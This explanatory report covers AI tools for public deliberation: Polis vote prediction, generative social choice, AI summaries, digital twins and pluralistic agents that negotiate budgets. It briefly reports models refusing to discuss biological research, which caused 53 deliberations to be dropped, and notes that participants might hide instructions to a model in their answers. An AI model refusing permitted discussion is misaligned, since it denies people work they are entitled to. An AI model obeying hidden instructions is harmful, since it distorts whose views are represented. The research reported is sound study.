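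A vote also carries little information. Two residents might agree that the county needs more housing, one because rents are high and the other because they own land to sell. A resident who disagrees cannot attach a reason to the vote, and the statement's author never has to answer. Tessler and colleagues think tools like Polis may miss the reasoning behind people's views. Polis participants can give reasons by writing new statements, but on average about 90 per cent only vote.

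The vote data cannot show whether anyone weighed opposing arguments, learned anything or changed their mind, which are the signs of deliberation that Fishkin looks for. In this respect, the consultation resembles a poll, except that respondents write the questions. This is an advantage over most polls and over the Habermas Machine experiments, in which researchers chose the questions, because residents could raise matters that no official had thought to ask about.

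### A large turnout that chose itself

The consultation was open to all of Warren County, and the 7,890 people who took part equal about one in twenty of its residents. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* instead equates the turnout to one in ten residents of Bowling Green alone. Even one in twenty is high, since Small and colleagues put typical engagement for a town like Bowling Green at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent.

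The participants selected themselves, however, and the organisers stored no demographic data. As a result, nobody can compare them with the county's population, adjust the results for groups that stayed away, or check whether the outreach in mosques and the multilingual publicity reduced the usual skew in who takes part.

A larger turnout would not necessarily make the votes more representative of residents' views. Suppose residents are evenly split on a proposal, but 10 per cent of its supporters vote and only 5 per cent of its opponents do. Two thirds of the votes will be in favour. Doubling both rates leaves the result at two thirds, because a bigger sample reduces random error but not the bias from unequal turnout.

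Some participants vote far more than others. Small and colleagues report that how much people vote can differ between opinion groups, which makes overall totals hard to interpret. Comparing results group by group helps, but uneven voting within a group can cause the same problem.

### What the county did with the votes

Most of the deliberation took place among the hundred or so volunteers. Their eight groups met monthly, reviewed the public's votes and combined them with their own ideas. The result was Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which the volunteers presented to the county's governing body on April 30, 2026, with nine priority initiatives. Organisers did not use a lottery to choose the volunteers or the thousands of people who supplied ideas and reactions.

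The plan includes some popular ideas, such as redevelopment of the riverfront, which Gorman said in Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* had over 80 per cent positive feedback. But none of its nine initiatives mentions traffic on Scottsville Road, which the organisers' report lists as something they "heard about a lot". The plan also gives no vote totals for the initiatives, so residents cannot tell from it which proposals began with the public or why others are missing.

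A second document, *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), follows the votes more closely. It sorts the results under the headings of the county's next comprehensive plan, which will guide zoning and public investment. It uses a "Consensus Index" to separate ideas with support across opinion groups from divisive ones. It identifies Scottsville Road as one of the most immediate concerns. Residents also strongly supported sidewalks and farmland protection, and tended to dislike the idea of branding Bowling Green as an "AI capital". The analysis is a starting point for committees, which can reach different conclusions.

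In Jigsaw's survey of local leaders, 90 per cent said they understood the community's wishes better, and they estimated that the AI report had saved them an average of 28 days of work. Google Cloud says that 83 per cent of surveyed residents expected it to lead to a better plan. These figures come from the company that made the software, and they measure satisfaction with the report, not its accuracy.

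### Votes that nobody cast

With 7,890 participants and 3,940 statements, a complete table for Bowling Green would have about 31.1 million cells. Participants filled in just over one million of them. Gaps are a common problem in large Polis conversations, where Small and colleagues say more than 90 per cent of the table may be empty.

Polis limits this problem by making a statement more likely to appear if it helps to distinguish the opinion groups, has high agreement, attracts few passes or is new. At any given moment, a statement's odds of appearing are the same for everyone. If Polis showed housing statements mostly to people likely to support them, the totals would exaggerate the statements' popularity. But people who vote early and never return still miss statements added later.

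Another option is to predict the missing votes. In 2023, Small and colleagues gave a language model a participant's previous votes and asked whether that person would agree with another statement. The model's stated probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that when it gave a 90 per cent chance of agreement, people agreed about 90 per cent of the time. The model was at least 90 per cent confident in most of its predictions.

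A model can be well calibrated across all votes and still be wrong about particular people. If it gives 100 residents a 90 per cent chance of agreeing and 90 do agree, it is perfectly calibrated, even if the ten it misjudged all belong to the same small community. Small and colleagues warn that predictions may systematically misrepresent people whose views do not fit familiar ideological patterns. They also had an early version of the language model Claude vote on the statements from the 2018 conversation, and its votes were significantly closer to those of the more progressive group. Newer models may behave differently.

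Predicting the missing votes, even very accurately, would produce a result based mostly on predictions. Filling every gap in Bowling Green would add about 30 million predicted votes, 29 for each real one. At 95 per cent accuracy, 1.5 million of them would be wrong, which is more than the number of votes people cast.

Small and colleagues suggest publishing real and predicted totals side by side, with error margins, or using predictions only where confidence is high. Polis could also use predictions to save time without including them in the totals, by showing people the statements on which their votes are hardest to predict. Small and colleagues reject replacing participants with simulations on ethical and performance grounds, and say it would be "catastrophic" for deliberation at scale. Their method nevertheless provides part of the technology for replacing participants. The Habermas Machine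 also relies on predicted preferences, but its participants then judge the winning drafts themselves.

### Generative social choice

Polis can highlight only statements that somebody wrote, so it may miss a position that a group of residents shares but none of the 3,940 statements expresses well. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, proposed having a language model write new statements and then selecting a short list, or slate, that represents people in proportion to their numbers.

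Suppose there are n people and the slate will have k statements. Write uᵢ(α) for how well statement α captures person i's view. The method puts two kinds of question, or query, to the model:

- A discriminative query gives the model a person i and a statement α, and asks for uᵢ(α). It predicts a rating.
- A generative query gives it a group of people S and a number r, and asks for the statement whose r-th highest rating within S is as high as possible.

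If r is 1, the model only has to satisfy one person, but if r equals the size of the group, it must look for something that even the least satisfied member can accept, which may be bland.

To represent 100 people with five statements, the procedure first searches for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest and sets those people aside. It then does the same for the remaining 80, and continues until everyone has a statement.

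The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. In plain words, a group that is large enough to deserve a statement, and that could agree on one, must not go entirely unheard. Formally, a slate W meets the condition if there is a way of assigning each person i to a statement ω(i) in W, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), such that no group S, possible statement α and rating θ satisfy all three of these:

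1. |S| ≥ n/k
2. uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
3. uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

Suppose there are 100 people and five statements, and 20 of those people would all rate the same possible statement at 5 or above. At least one of the 20 must then be assigned a statement that he or she rates at 5 or above. This guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not only those on a list, but it is fairly weak for individuals because only one of the 20 has to be satisfied.

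Suppose the procedure did leave such a group with ratings below 5. At the start of the round in which it first set aside one of the group's members, all 20 were still available, so there was a statement that 20 available people would rate at 5 or above. The procedure picks the statement with the highest 20th-best rating, so everyone it set aside in that round, including the group's member, rated their statement at least 5. This contradicts the assumption.

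If the population is very large, a prompt containing everyone's views would be too long. Fish and colleagues show that random samples can be enough if people's preferences have enough structure. The required sample size grows in proportion to k⁴(d + log(k/δ)), where d measures how complex the preferences are and δ is the accepted risk of failure, so it does not depend on the number of people. The procedure must still predict every person's rating of each new statement, but it can do this one person at a time.

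All of this assumes that the model answers perfectly. In tests, the ratings predicted by GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from 2024, were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), shows how such errors limit what any procedure can guarantee. If predictions can be off by up to β points and the model's drafts can fall short of the best possible statement by up to δ points (a different δ from the one above), no procedure can guarantee a group a shortfall smaller than 2β + δ. Even with perfect drafting and predictions that are never more than one point off, the shortfall could still be two points, which is the difference between "excellently" and "well" on the trial's scale.

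For the trial, 100 US residents answered questions about abortion and rated five example statements. From their answers, the system produced five new statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A fresh sample of 100 people then rated the new statements. The researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well".

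These ratings came from real people, which makes them much better evidence than the model's own predictions. But the elaborate procedure did only modestly better than simply giving GPT-4o all the answers and asking for five statements, which got one of the top two ratings from 78 people. Abortion is also a favourable test, because many people hold one of a few familiar positions. Each statement has to express a person's whole view of the subject, which would be hard for a question as broad as what a county should look like in 2050. The first group's surveys took a median of 26 minutes, slightly longer than the 22 minutes or so it would take to cast 131 votes at ten seconds each.

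Fish and colleagues do not want high-stakes decisions to rest on predictions alone. They propose that participants vote on the slate alongside statements written by other participants. Organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a large group that the slate did not represent. This check would limit the harm from bad predictions and from participants who hide instructions to the model in their answers, but it would take more of people's time.

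### Whether AI summaries represent contributors

In Bowling Green, the AI wrote topic summaries with no guarantee that they would represent views in proportion to how many residents held them. The best evidence on how well such summaries work comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which compares 18 models using DeliberationBank, its dataset of 3,000 opinions and 4,500 human judgments.

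The study's automatic judge compared each summary with every opinion it was based on. It scored from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented that opinion and how informative, neutral and suitable for policymaking it was. Average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. Quality improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. Most of Bowling Green's subtopics had fewer than 100 ideas, so Sensemaker's method of summarising one subtopic at a time may be sensible, although DeliberationBank did not test Sensemaker.

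To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Some participants said their opinion differed from most Americans'. Summaries represented these people less well than the others, by up to 0.08 points on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to identify opinions whose content was unusual compared with others on the same side or topic. For these opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for randomly chosen groups of the same size.

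A gap of 0.08 is about as large as the difference between the best and worst models, so choosing a better model may not solve the problem. But these scores come from an automatic judge that agrees only moderately with people. The two methods also identified mostly different people, with less than 10 per cent overlap. Many who felt they were in a minority had written fairly ordinary opinions, often with a lot of uncertainty, while those with unusual arguments often did not see themselves as a minority. Neither method directly tests whether a summary includes the position that the fewest people hold, which is what a council would most want to know. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* adds that minority viewpoints are often scarce in models' training data too.

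The Bowling Green report has a small example of the problem in its AI summary of the equity and inclusion topic. The summary covers immigrants and refugees, cultural diversity, economic empowerment, accessibility and racial equity, but omits LGBTQ+ support. Residents submitted 21 ideas on LGBTQ+ support, as many as on racial equity and more than the 18 each on accessibility and economic empowerment. One omission doesn't establish a pattern. Anyone can find the 21 ideas in the published data, but a busy official might read only the summary.

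Small and colleagues suggested two safeguards in 2023. A language model could check a summary against each statement and alert an editor to the statements the summary represents worst. Organisers could also show each opinion group a short summary of its own views and ask for corrections. The first safeguard takes none of the residents' time but relies on another model's accuracy. The second would require residents to return for a few more minutes.

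## Models that speak for one particular person

Software that fills in missing Polis votes only has to predict whether someone would agree with a statement, but a model that deliberates on someone's behalf has to write what that person would say about a proposal they may never have seen. To judge how well it does this, researchers have to define faithful representation. Requiring the model to write exactly what the person would have written is a poor test, even though it is the most obvious definition.

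### Three standards for a faithful representative

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare three definitions of a digital representative. Several of them also helped build the Habermas Machine. They describe a group decision as a series of steps. At each step, the participants see the current state of the discussion, such as a question or a draft statement, and respond to it. A mechanism, such as an AI mediator, turns their responses into the next state. The last state is the outcome, and each participant's payoff is how much they favour it.

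Suppose an agent replaces Chloe, who wants to try a voting age of 16 in local elections first. The three standards are:

- Same words. In every situation, the agent is exactly as likely as Chloe to write any given text.
- Same effect at each step. Whatever people might value about the next state and the responses to it, they can expect the same amount of it with the agent as with Chloe.
- Same expected outcome. The agent can differ from Chloe along the way, as long as the participants' expected payoffs at the end are the same.

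Jarrett and colleagues argue that matching words is too strict a test because it requires the agent to copy Chloe's typos and turns of phrase, which may not affect the decision. It is also too lax, because no real agent matches perfectly, and a small mismatch in one message can grow as the mediator responds to it and others respond to the mediator.

The outcome standard is the loosest of the three. An agent that always matches Chloe's words also has the same effect at each step, and an agent with the same effect at each step leads to the same expected outcome. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose Chloe ends half her messages with an exclamation mark, while her agent makes all the same points but never uses one. If the mediator ignores punctuation, the outcome is the same, so the agent meets the outcome standard. It fails the word standard, and also the step standard if exclamation marks are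 among the things that people might value. The formal proof similarly uses an agent that keeps the person's content but always writes in one fixed style.

Jarrett and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness by outcomes. Write π\* for the way the real participants behave, π̃ for the way the group behaves when agents replace some or all of them, τ for the mechanism, ω for the outcome and Q for a function that gives each participant's payoff. Then:

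Representativity(π\*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π\*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

E is the average over many runs, and L measures the gap between how well each person does on average when the real people take part and when the agents do. The reported score is the largest gap across all the mechanisms and payoff functions under consideration. Despite the measure's name, a lower score is better, and a perfect representative scores zero.

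The maximum matters because a single mechanism can make an agent look better than it is. If a mediator ignores Chloe, her agent will score zero whatever it writes, because nothing it writes can change the outcome. A mediator that takes her input into account would expose the agent's errors.

Using several payoff functions matters too. Suppose the real Chloe always gets a result she rates 4 out of 7, while her agent gets her a 7 half the time and a 1 the other half. Both average 4, so a test that uses only her rating shows no difference. A second payoff function that counts only ratings of 3 or more would show one.

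Even an agent with a perfect score could get Chloe the result she wants by giving reasons that she rejects. This might not matter in a vote, but in a deliberation other people may change their minds because of what they think she believes.

### Replacing people's critiques

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records of 1,662 group episodes with 2,290 participants from the Habermas Machine research. In each episode, three to five people discussed one question. The agents took the participants' place only in criticising the first group statement, so real people still gave the opinions on the question.

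Each agent received the question, the person's opinion, the draft statement, and what the same person had written about other questions. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) two versions of Chinchilla on real critiques, one with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 30 billion. They trained on 1,332 episodes and tested on the other 330, and no participant or question appeared in both sets.

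One participant in the study supported a tax on large fortunes but worried that a severe one would drive wealthy people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model agreed with the draft and raised the same worry. The smaller fine-tuned model wrote that the draft captured "the nuances of the issue well" and left out the worry. Without fine-tuning, the larger model questioned whether there should be a tax at all, which is close to the opposite of the participant's view.

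The mediator then wrote revised statements from the agents' critiques, and the researchers compared these with the statements it had written from the participants' own critiques. With fine-tuned agents, predicted payoffs fell little or not at all, whether the agents replaced one person or the whole group. With agents that had no fine-tuning, payoffs fell significantly in both cases.

In a second test, another language model, PaLM 2, chose between the two statements. When the weakest agent replaced one randomly chosen person, its win rate was 13 percentage points below that of the real critiques. When agents of this kind replaced everyone, the gap was 30 points. The larger fine-tuned model did notably better than the others when agents replaced the whole group.

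Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. If one person is replaced and the agent writes something strange, the real critiques from the rest of the group still determine the revision, so the smaller gap for one replacement probably does not show that the agent represented the person faithfully. Replacing everyone is a harder test, but even then the mediator had each person's real opinion to work from. The observation also seems to conflict with the main Habermas Machine study's finding that critiques gave minorities more weight, although a minority of two people making the same point may have more influence than one person making an unusual one.

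No participant judged whether an agent had spoken for them accurately. A model that predicts how much people will agree with a statement supplied the payoffs, and PaLM 2 made the other judgment. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the strongest test and call for it in future work. The agents are also versions of a 2022 model, so current models might do much better. Jarrett and colleagues wanted to help researchers simulate and improve decision procedures before people use them, and they say they do not advocate using agents as substitutes for human accountability.

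In the same experiment, a person's past opinions and critiques helped the agent far more than a demographic profile did, and adding the profile to those texts made almost no difference. But the texts came from the same kind of exercise as the test, so they were unusually good evidence about the person.

### Digital twins built from long surveys

Most attempts to model individuals start from a survey or an interview. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), researchers build a digital twin by prompting a model with one person's past answers, interview transcripts and other personal information, in addition to background characteristics such as age and education.

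*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of digital twins so far. The researchers ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people, who had previously spent an average of 145 minutes each answering more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking and economic preferences. They put all of each person's earlier answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and asked it the same new questions as the person. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

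They scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, taken as a fraction of the scale's length. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that give higher answers than other twins. It is 1 when the relationship is perfect and 0 when there is none.

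| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of about 0.2 to the correlation between height and intelligence. The difference in accuracy between the full twins and the demographic twins was not statistically significant.

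The fuller data improved correlation more than accuracy. The study illustrates how this can happen with two people from similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but only the full twins' answers show who feels less in control. Such twins could help a researcher rank people by how receptive they are to a policy, but they would be much less useful to a person who wanted a twin to state their position.

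Peng and colleagues identify five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average they were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.
- Stereotyping. The twins' answers were closer still to those of a model that knew only demographics. In a study of pricing rules, for example, the twins of liberals exaggerated liberals' support for regulation.
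- Representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
- Ideological bias. Twins were more likely than their humans to say that people can be trusted. They also objected less to hiring algorithms and saw targeted advertising as less of an intrusion.
- Hyper-rationality. Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, including ones about fees and surcharges that many people got wrong.

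Several of these would be especially harmful in a deliberation. Organisers of minipublics make an effort to include people with less education and lower incomes, whom twins represent less well. Correlations were also lower on political questions than on others. And twins responded less than people did when asked to consider the other side of an issue, which is a large part of what deliberation is for.

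### Richer data and newer models

Peng and colleagues tested whether a better model would solve the problem. They tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, two Gemini models (including Gemini 3 Pro) and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the survey data. None significantly outperformed the original. A summary about a tenth as long as the full survey worked about as well.

Part of the difficulty may be that even 500 answers contain little information about how someone will respond to an unfamiliar question, at least in a form these methods could use. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical model on the survey data and up to 650 other people's answers to each new question. Even with those extra answers, which the twins did not have, the correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29.

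Other evidence is more encouraging. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built models of 1,052 US adults from surveys and two-hour interviews with an AI interviewer. Their 2026 revision uses Claude Opus 5.5. It reports how often each simulation chose the same answer as the person on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour:

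| Method | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% |
| Survey | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Survey and interview | 72.8% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row matters because people do not always give the same answer twice. Adding the survey and interview closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of simulations based on demographics and people's consistency with their own earlier answers. If the same rates applied to an agent that joined fifty deliberations on someone's behalf, it would start from the wrong answer in about fourteen, while the person would contradict their own earlier answer in about ten.

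Park and colleagues also retested some of the distortions that Peng and colleagues had found. Simulations given only demographics matched a generic model more often (75 per cent of the time) than they matched the person (61 per cent). Adding the survey and interview reversed this, with simulations matching the generic model 64 per cent of the time and the person 73 per cent. Gaps in accuracy between education and income groups also shrank. Across eight statistical distortions, the richer data closed a median of 53.5 per cent of the gap between demographics-only simulations and people, but did not eliminate any of the distortions.

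The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different kinds of questions. Peng and colleagues mostly used new scenarios and experiments. Park and colleagues used the General Social Survey, which covers subjects that people had already discussed at length in their interviews, such as work, religion and politics. They removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

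In games where people divided or risked real money, the richer data did not improve predictions. The average error with it was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographics alone and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Knowing what people say about themselves seems to help much more in predicting their other answers than in predicting what they do when money is at stake.

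HugAgent, a test by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, evaluates models more directly on unfamiliar situations. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese report, describes interviews with 54 people on universal health care, public surveillance and denser housing. The best model inferred their current beliefs correctly 77.56 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the circumstances and asked the models how each person would respond, the best score was 68.61 per cent. By comparison, people's own answers were 85.66 per cent consistent after two weeks.

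The interviews raised GPT-4o's score on new situations from 39.83 to 63.11 per cent. But more rounds did not reliably add to the gain, and one smaller model's score fell from 61.79 to 58.96 per cent as the interviews got longer.

On health care, GPT-4o was nearly 89 per cent accurate in predicting the direction of a change in attitude, but only about 49 per cent accurate in predicting whether a person's attitude would change at all. This is a serious weakness in an agent that deliberates on someone's behalf. It might state the person's opening position well, then keep that position after an argument that would have persuaded them, or change it after one that would not have.

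### Matching the average and matching each person

Suppose that 70 of 100 residents support a new bus lane and 30 oppose it, and that a model has these totals but no information about which residents are supporters. Its most accurate option is to predict "support" for everyone. This is right for 70 people, but it produces a tally of 100 to 0. If the model instead gives each resident a random answer, with a 70 per cent chance of "support", the tally will be close to 70 to 30, but the answers will be right for only about 58 people, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

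The method that is better at predicting individuals is therefore worse at representing the population. Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict each person's answers well and still understate how much people differ. In their most extreme comparison, giving everyone the most common answer matched people's answers almost as often as predicting from their demographics did, but it represented nobody in the minority. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center study, Smith (2026) found that synthetic survey respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

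The opposite pattern also occurs. In one of the studies by Peng and colleagues, people and their digital twins rated how far various online advertising practices violated their privacy. The twins' scores barely correlated with those of the people they modelled, but as a group the twins ranked the practices in much the same order. A regulator deciding which practice to look at first might find that ranking useful, but no individual could safely have let a twin answer for them.

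### A twin for every citizen, or for every party

The most ambitious use of these models would be to let them vote, which César Hidalgo proposed in 2018 under the name augmented democracy. In an election, voters choose between bundles of policies, and many like some policies in each. Voting on every policy separately would solve this problem, but few people have the time. Hidalgo proposed that each citizen train a personal software agent to study the proposals and act as their representative.

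This differs from electing a single AI politician, which people have tried with little success. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports that a candidate campaigning as an "AI mayor" in Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. The thesis also includes an early test of Hidalgo's idea. Gudiño-Rosero published this test with Hidalgo and Umberto Grandi in 2024.

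The test used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers on a website saw pairs of policy proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and chose the one they preferred. The data cover 267 people, 67 proposals and 8,719 choices, or about 33 choices per person. Since 67 proposals make 2,211 possible pairs, the average person judged about 1.5 per cent of them.

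The researchers fine-tuned six language models on data from half of the participants and used them to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 77 per cent of the time and the next three 69 to 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models mostly did better than assuming that people on the left always prefer Lula's policies and people on the right Bolsonaro's. They could also predict choices between two policies from the same candidate, where that assumption doesn't help.

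For this test, however, the models had only demographic facts about the people whose choices they predicted, such as age, education and political orientation. They were closer to persona agents than to digital twins, and would have predicted the same vote for two people with the same profile. They were also more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without one. Some models often changed their answer when the researchers reversed the order of the two proposals.

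The results for the whole group were stronger. The researchers calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its pairings in which people chose it. The choices of a random 5 per cent of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 per cent of the variation in win rates based on all 267 participants. Adding predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75 per cent. When the sample was 25 per cent of participants, adding predictions raised the figure by only 7 to 10 percentage points. The experiment estimated the views of the 267 volunteers, so it did not show that the method can estimate the views of Brazilians in general. The researchers concluded in 2024 that language models were not ready for full augmented democracy, and the models they tested are now long out of date.

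In a thesis from October 2026, Gudiño-Rosero extends the approach from citizens to political parties and builds an agent for each of a party's members of the Swiss parliament, using speeches, votes and documents from 2003 to 2023. Software organises these into a knowledge graph, which links each policy to the decisions and documents about it so that a reader can trace an agent's claim back to its source. The party's agents then deliberate through a mediator, in a design borrowed from the Habermas Machine, and produce a joint statement.

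Gudiño-Rosero gives several reasons for modelling parties. A party's views are scattered across thousands of records that few people could read. The usual ways of studying those views are incomplete, since party discipline can hide disagreement in votes and conventions attract the most active members. Lawmakers' records are also public, so the method needs no data from citizens. The thesis cites concerns that personal twins could replace citizens' own judgment, and that increasingly detailed models of individuals could enable surveillance. Modelling politicians from what they have said in office avoids much of the surveillance problem. It also avoids the attention limit, but only by having parties speak for citizens again.

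The thesis compares the agents' statements with official party communications on twelve proposals put to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The agents' statements often covered a larger share of the views within the party than the official communications did, mainly for parties of the left and centre. This comparison favours the agents, because parties often write official communications to present a united front. Mistakes are also harder to define for a party's agent than for a citizen's twin, because a citizen can read and reject what the twin has written, but party members may disagree about whether a statement represents them.

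## Pluralistic agents: one interview, then an agent speaks

A pluralistic agent starts from three short replies in a chat, while the best digital twins start from hundreds of survey answers or a two-hour interview. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind developed pluralistic agents in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They first tested the agents on simulated people to see what gives an agent influence, then asked 746 real people how they felt about having one speak for them.

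### From interview to policy

Each agent represents one person on one topic. It opens the interview by listing four priorities and asking how to divide a budget among them. On AI and privacy, for example, the money could go towards requiring companies to get consent before using personal data, limiting government surveillance, reducing how much data AI systems use, or giving people ownership of their data. After the person replies, the agent asks two follow-up questions. It never asks for percentages in these, so it learns mostly about the person's reasons.

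In one interview about AI in biological research, a simulated person wanted accountability and tight restrictions. The agent asked what would hold developers accountable, and the person suggested signed safety tests and permanent logs. The agent then asked how to keep such rules from slowing urgent medical work, and the person suggested automated checklists.

The agent then joins four others in a text chat. Each sends one message per round under an alias, because in human groups speaking time often varies with status and gender. The agent may not attribute to the person a view they never expressed or accept a proposal on their behalf. If the discussion undermines the person's reasons, the agent may change its position, but it must present the new position as what the person would probably think. This rule is sensible but hard to follow, given how poorly GPT-4o did in the HugAgent tests at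 predicting whether people would change their minds.

A separate agent, the Policy Writer, drafts a budget after each round and revises it after the next. It has instructions to make real changes, usually moving at least one priority by ten percentage points or more, unless the group clearly favours the current draft. Some of the change between drafts therefore results from these instructions.

If the interview takes five minutes, 1,000 people spend about 83 person-hours on a question, a third of what the Habermas Machine needs. But each topic has its own interview, so a resident with forty questions a year would still spend more than three hours being interviewed. This is also a weak form of delegation, because the person instructs the agent but cannot correct it.

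### Why the researchers switched to budgets

In an earlier version, the agents wrote rules for AI swarms, which are groups of AI agents that coordinate with little human direction. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 deliberations on behalf of 368 personas, fictional Americans whose life stories a language model wrote. The agents could talk for up to 20 rounds, but the Policy Writer could stop them after five, and it did so every time because they already agreed.

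The personas were easy to satisfy, and real people may have been harder. In 90 per cent of cases, a persona said the final policy contained the rule it most wanted. But personas also said this 69 per cent of the time about policies from other groups, where they had no agent, so most of their satisfaction did not depend on having a representative. The policies were also very similar, and 916 of the 1,000 required human approval for some kind of action. Allowing up to ten rules probably made agreement easier too, since a group could add one member's favourite rule without removing anyone else's.

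The researchers wanted lasting disagreement, so they gave the agents a fixed budget. Any increase for one priority required a cut to another.

### Measuring influence

For the main influence experiment, Anthis and colleagues started 6,000 deliberations between agents representing personas. They dropped 53 because models refused to discuss biological research, which left 5,947. Each persona gave its own preferred budget before the discussion, and the researchers measured how close the group's final budget came to it:

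similarity = 100 − ½ × (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|)

Here p is the percentage that the persona would give to a priority, and g is the percentage that the group gives it. Half the sum of the differences is called the total variation distance. It is the number of percentage points that someone would have to move to turn one budget into the other. In this invented example, the differences add up to 40, so the distance is 20 and the similarity is 80:

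| | Consent | Limits on surveillance | Less data | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona's budget | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Group's budget | 30 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| Difference | 20 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

The researchers randomly varied six things about each agent, and five of them affected its influence. The main experiment used models from five companies. The sizes below come from a second run of 6,000 deliberations, which used only Google's Gemini models and found the same five factors significant:

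| What varied | Effect on similarity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Message length | +0.36 for every 10 extra words |
| Cooperativeness, from 1 to 10 | −0.34 for every point |
| Stating the persona's exact percentages | +2.45 |
| Demanding more than the persona wanted | +2.12 |
| Speaking later in the round | +0.44 for every position |
| Model | 1.28 between the least and most influential |
| Analytical rather than emotional argument | no significant effect |

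These effects are large relative to the benefit of taking part. In the Gemini run, the final budget was 74.99 points similar to the budget of a persona with an agent in the group, and 68.77 points similar to the budgets of personas without one. Having an agent in the discussion therefore raised similarity by about 6.2 points on average. Raising message length from 5 words to 100 added 3.4 points, and lowering cooperativeness from 10 to 1 added 3.1. If these effects add up, an agent that wrote longer messages, cooperated less and stated its persona's numbers would gain 8.9 points over one that did none of these things, which is more than the average benefit of taking part.

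Models from different companies differed more in influence than the Gemini models did. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than each of the other four models, and Mistral Large had less. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not differ significantly from one another.

Reassuringly, agents gained nothing by exaggerating their persona's demands, and in the main experiment exaggeration worked less well than stating them accurately. The Policy Writer drafts straight after the last speaker, so the most recent messages may carry extra weight. An organiser may be able to remove this advantage of speaking late easily, by rotating the order.

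### Equal numbers of agents, unequal influence

Political influence can be unequal even when everyone has one agent, because a resident who knows to ask for long messages, exact numbers and no compromise gets a budget closer to the one they want. Since the budget is fixed, people who want something else get less of it.

Anthis and colleagues point out that a more forceful agent could be justified for people with more detailed or assertive views, but the experiment assigned the instructions at random, so the extra influence was unrelated to how much a persona cared. As far as the experiment could measure, it didn't come from better reasoning either. Agents told to build logical arguments with evidence did no better than agents told to make simple emotional appeals, which is a bad sign for a process meant to reward good reasons.

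If everyone learned the trick, influence might become equal again, but every agent would be long-winded and stubborn. Users may push agents in that direction. In the later study with real people, those who happened to get less cooperative agents rated having an agent, compared with speaking for themselves, more favourably than the average participant did. Eighty per cent of participants were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate the process.

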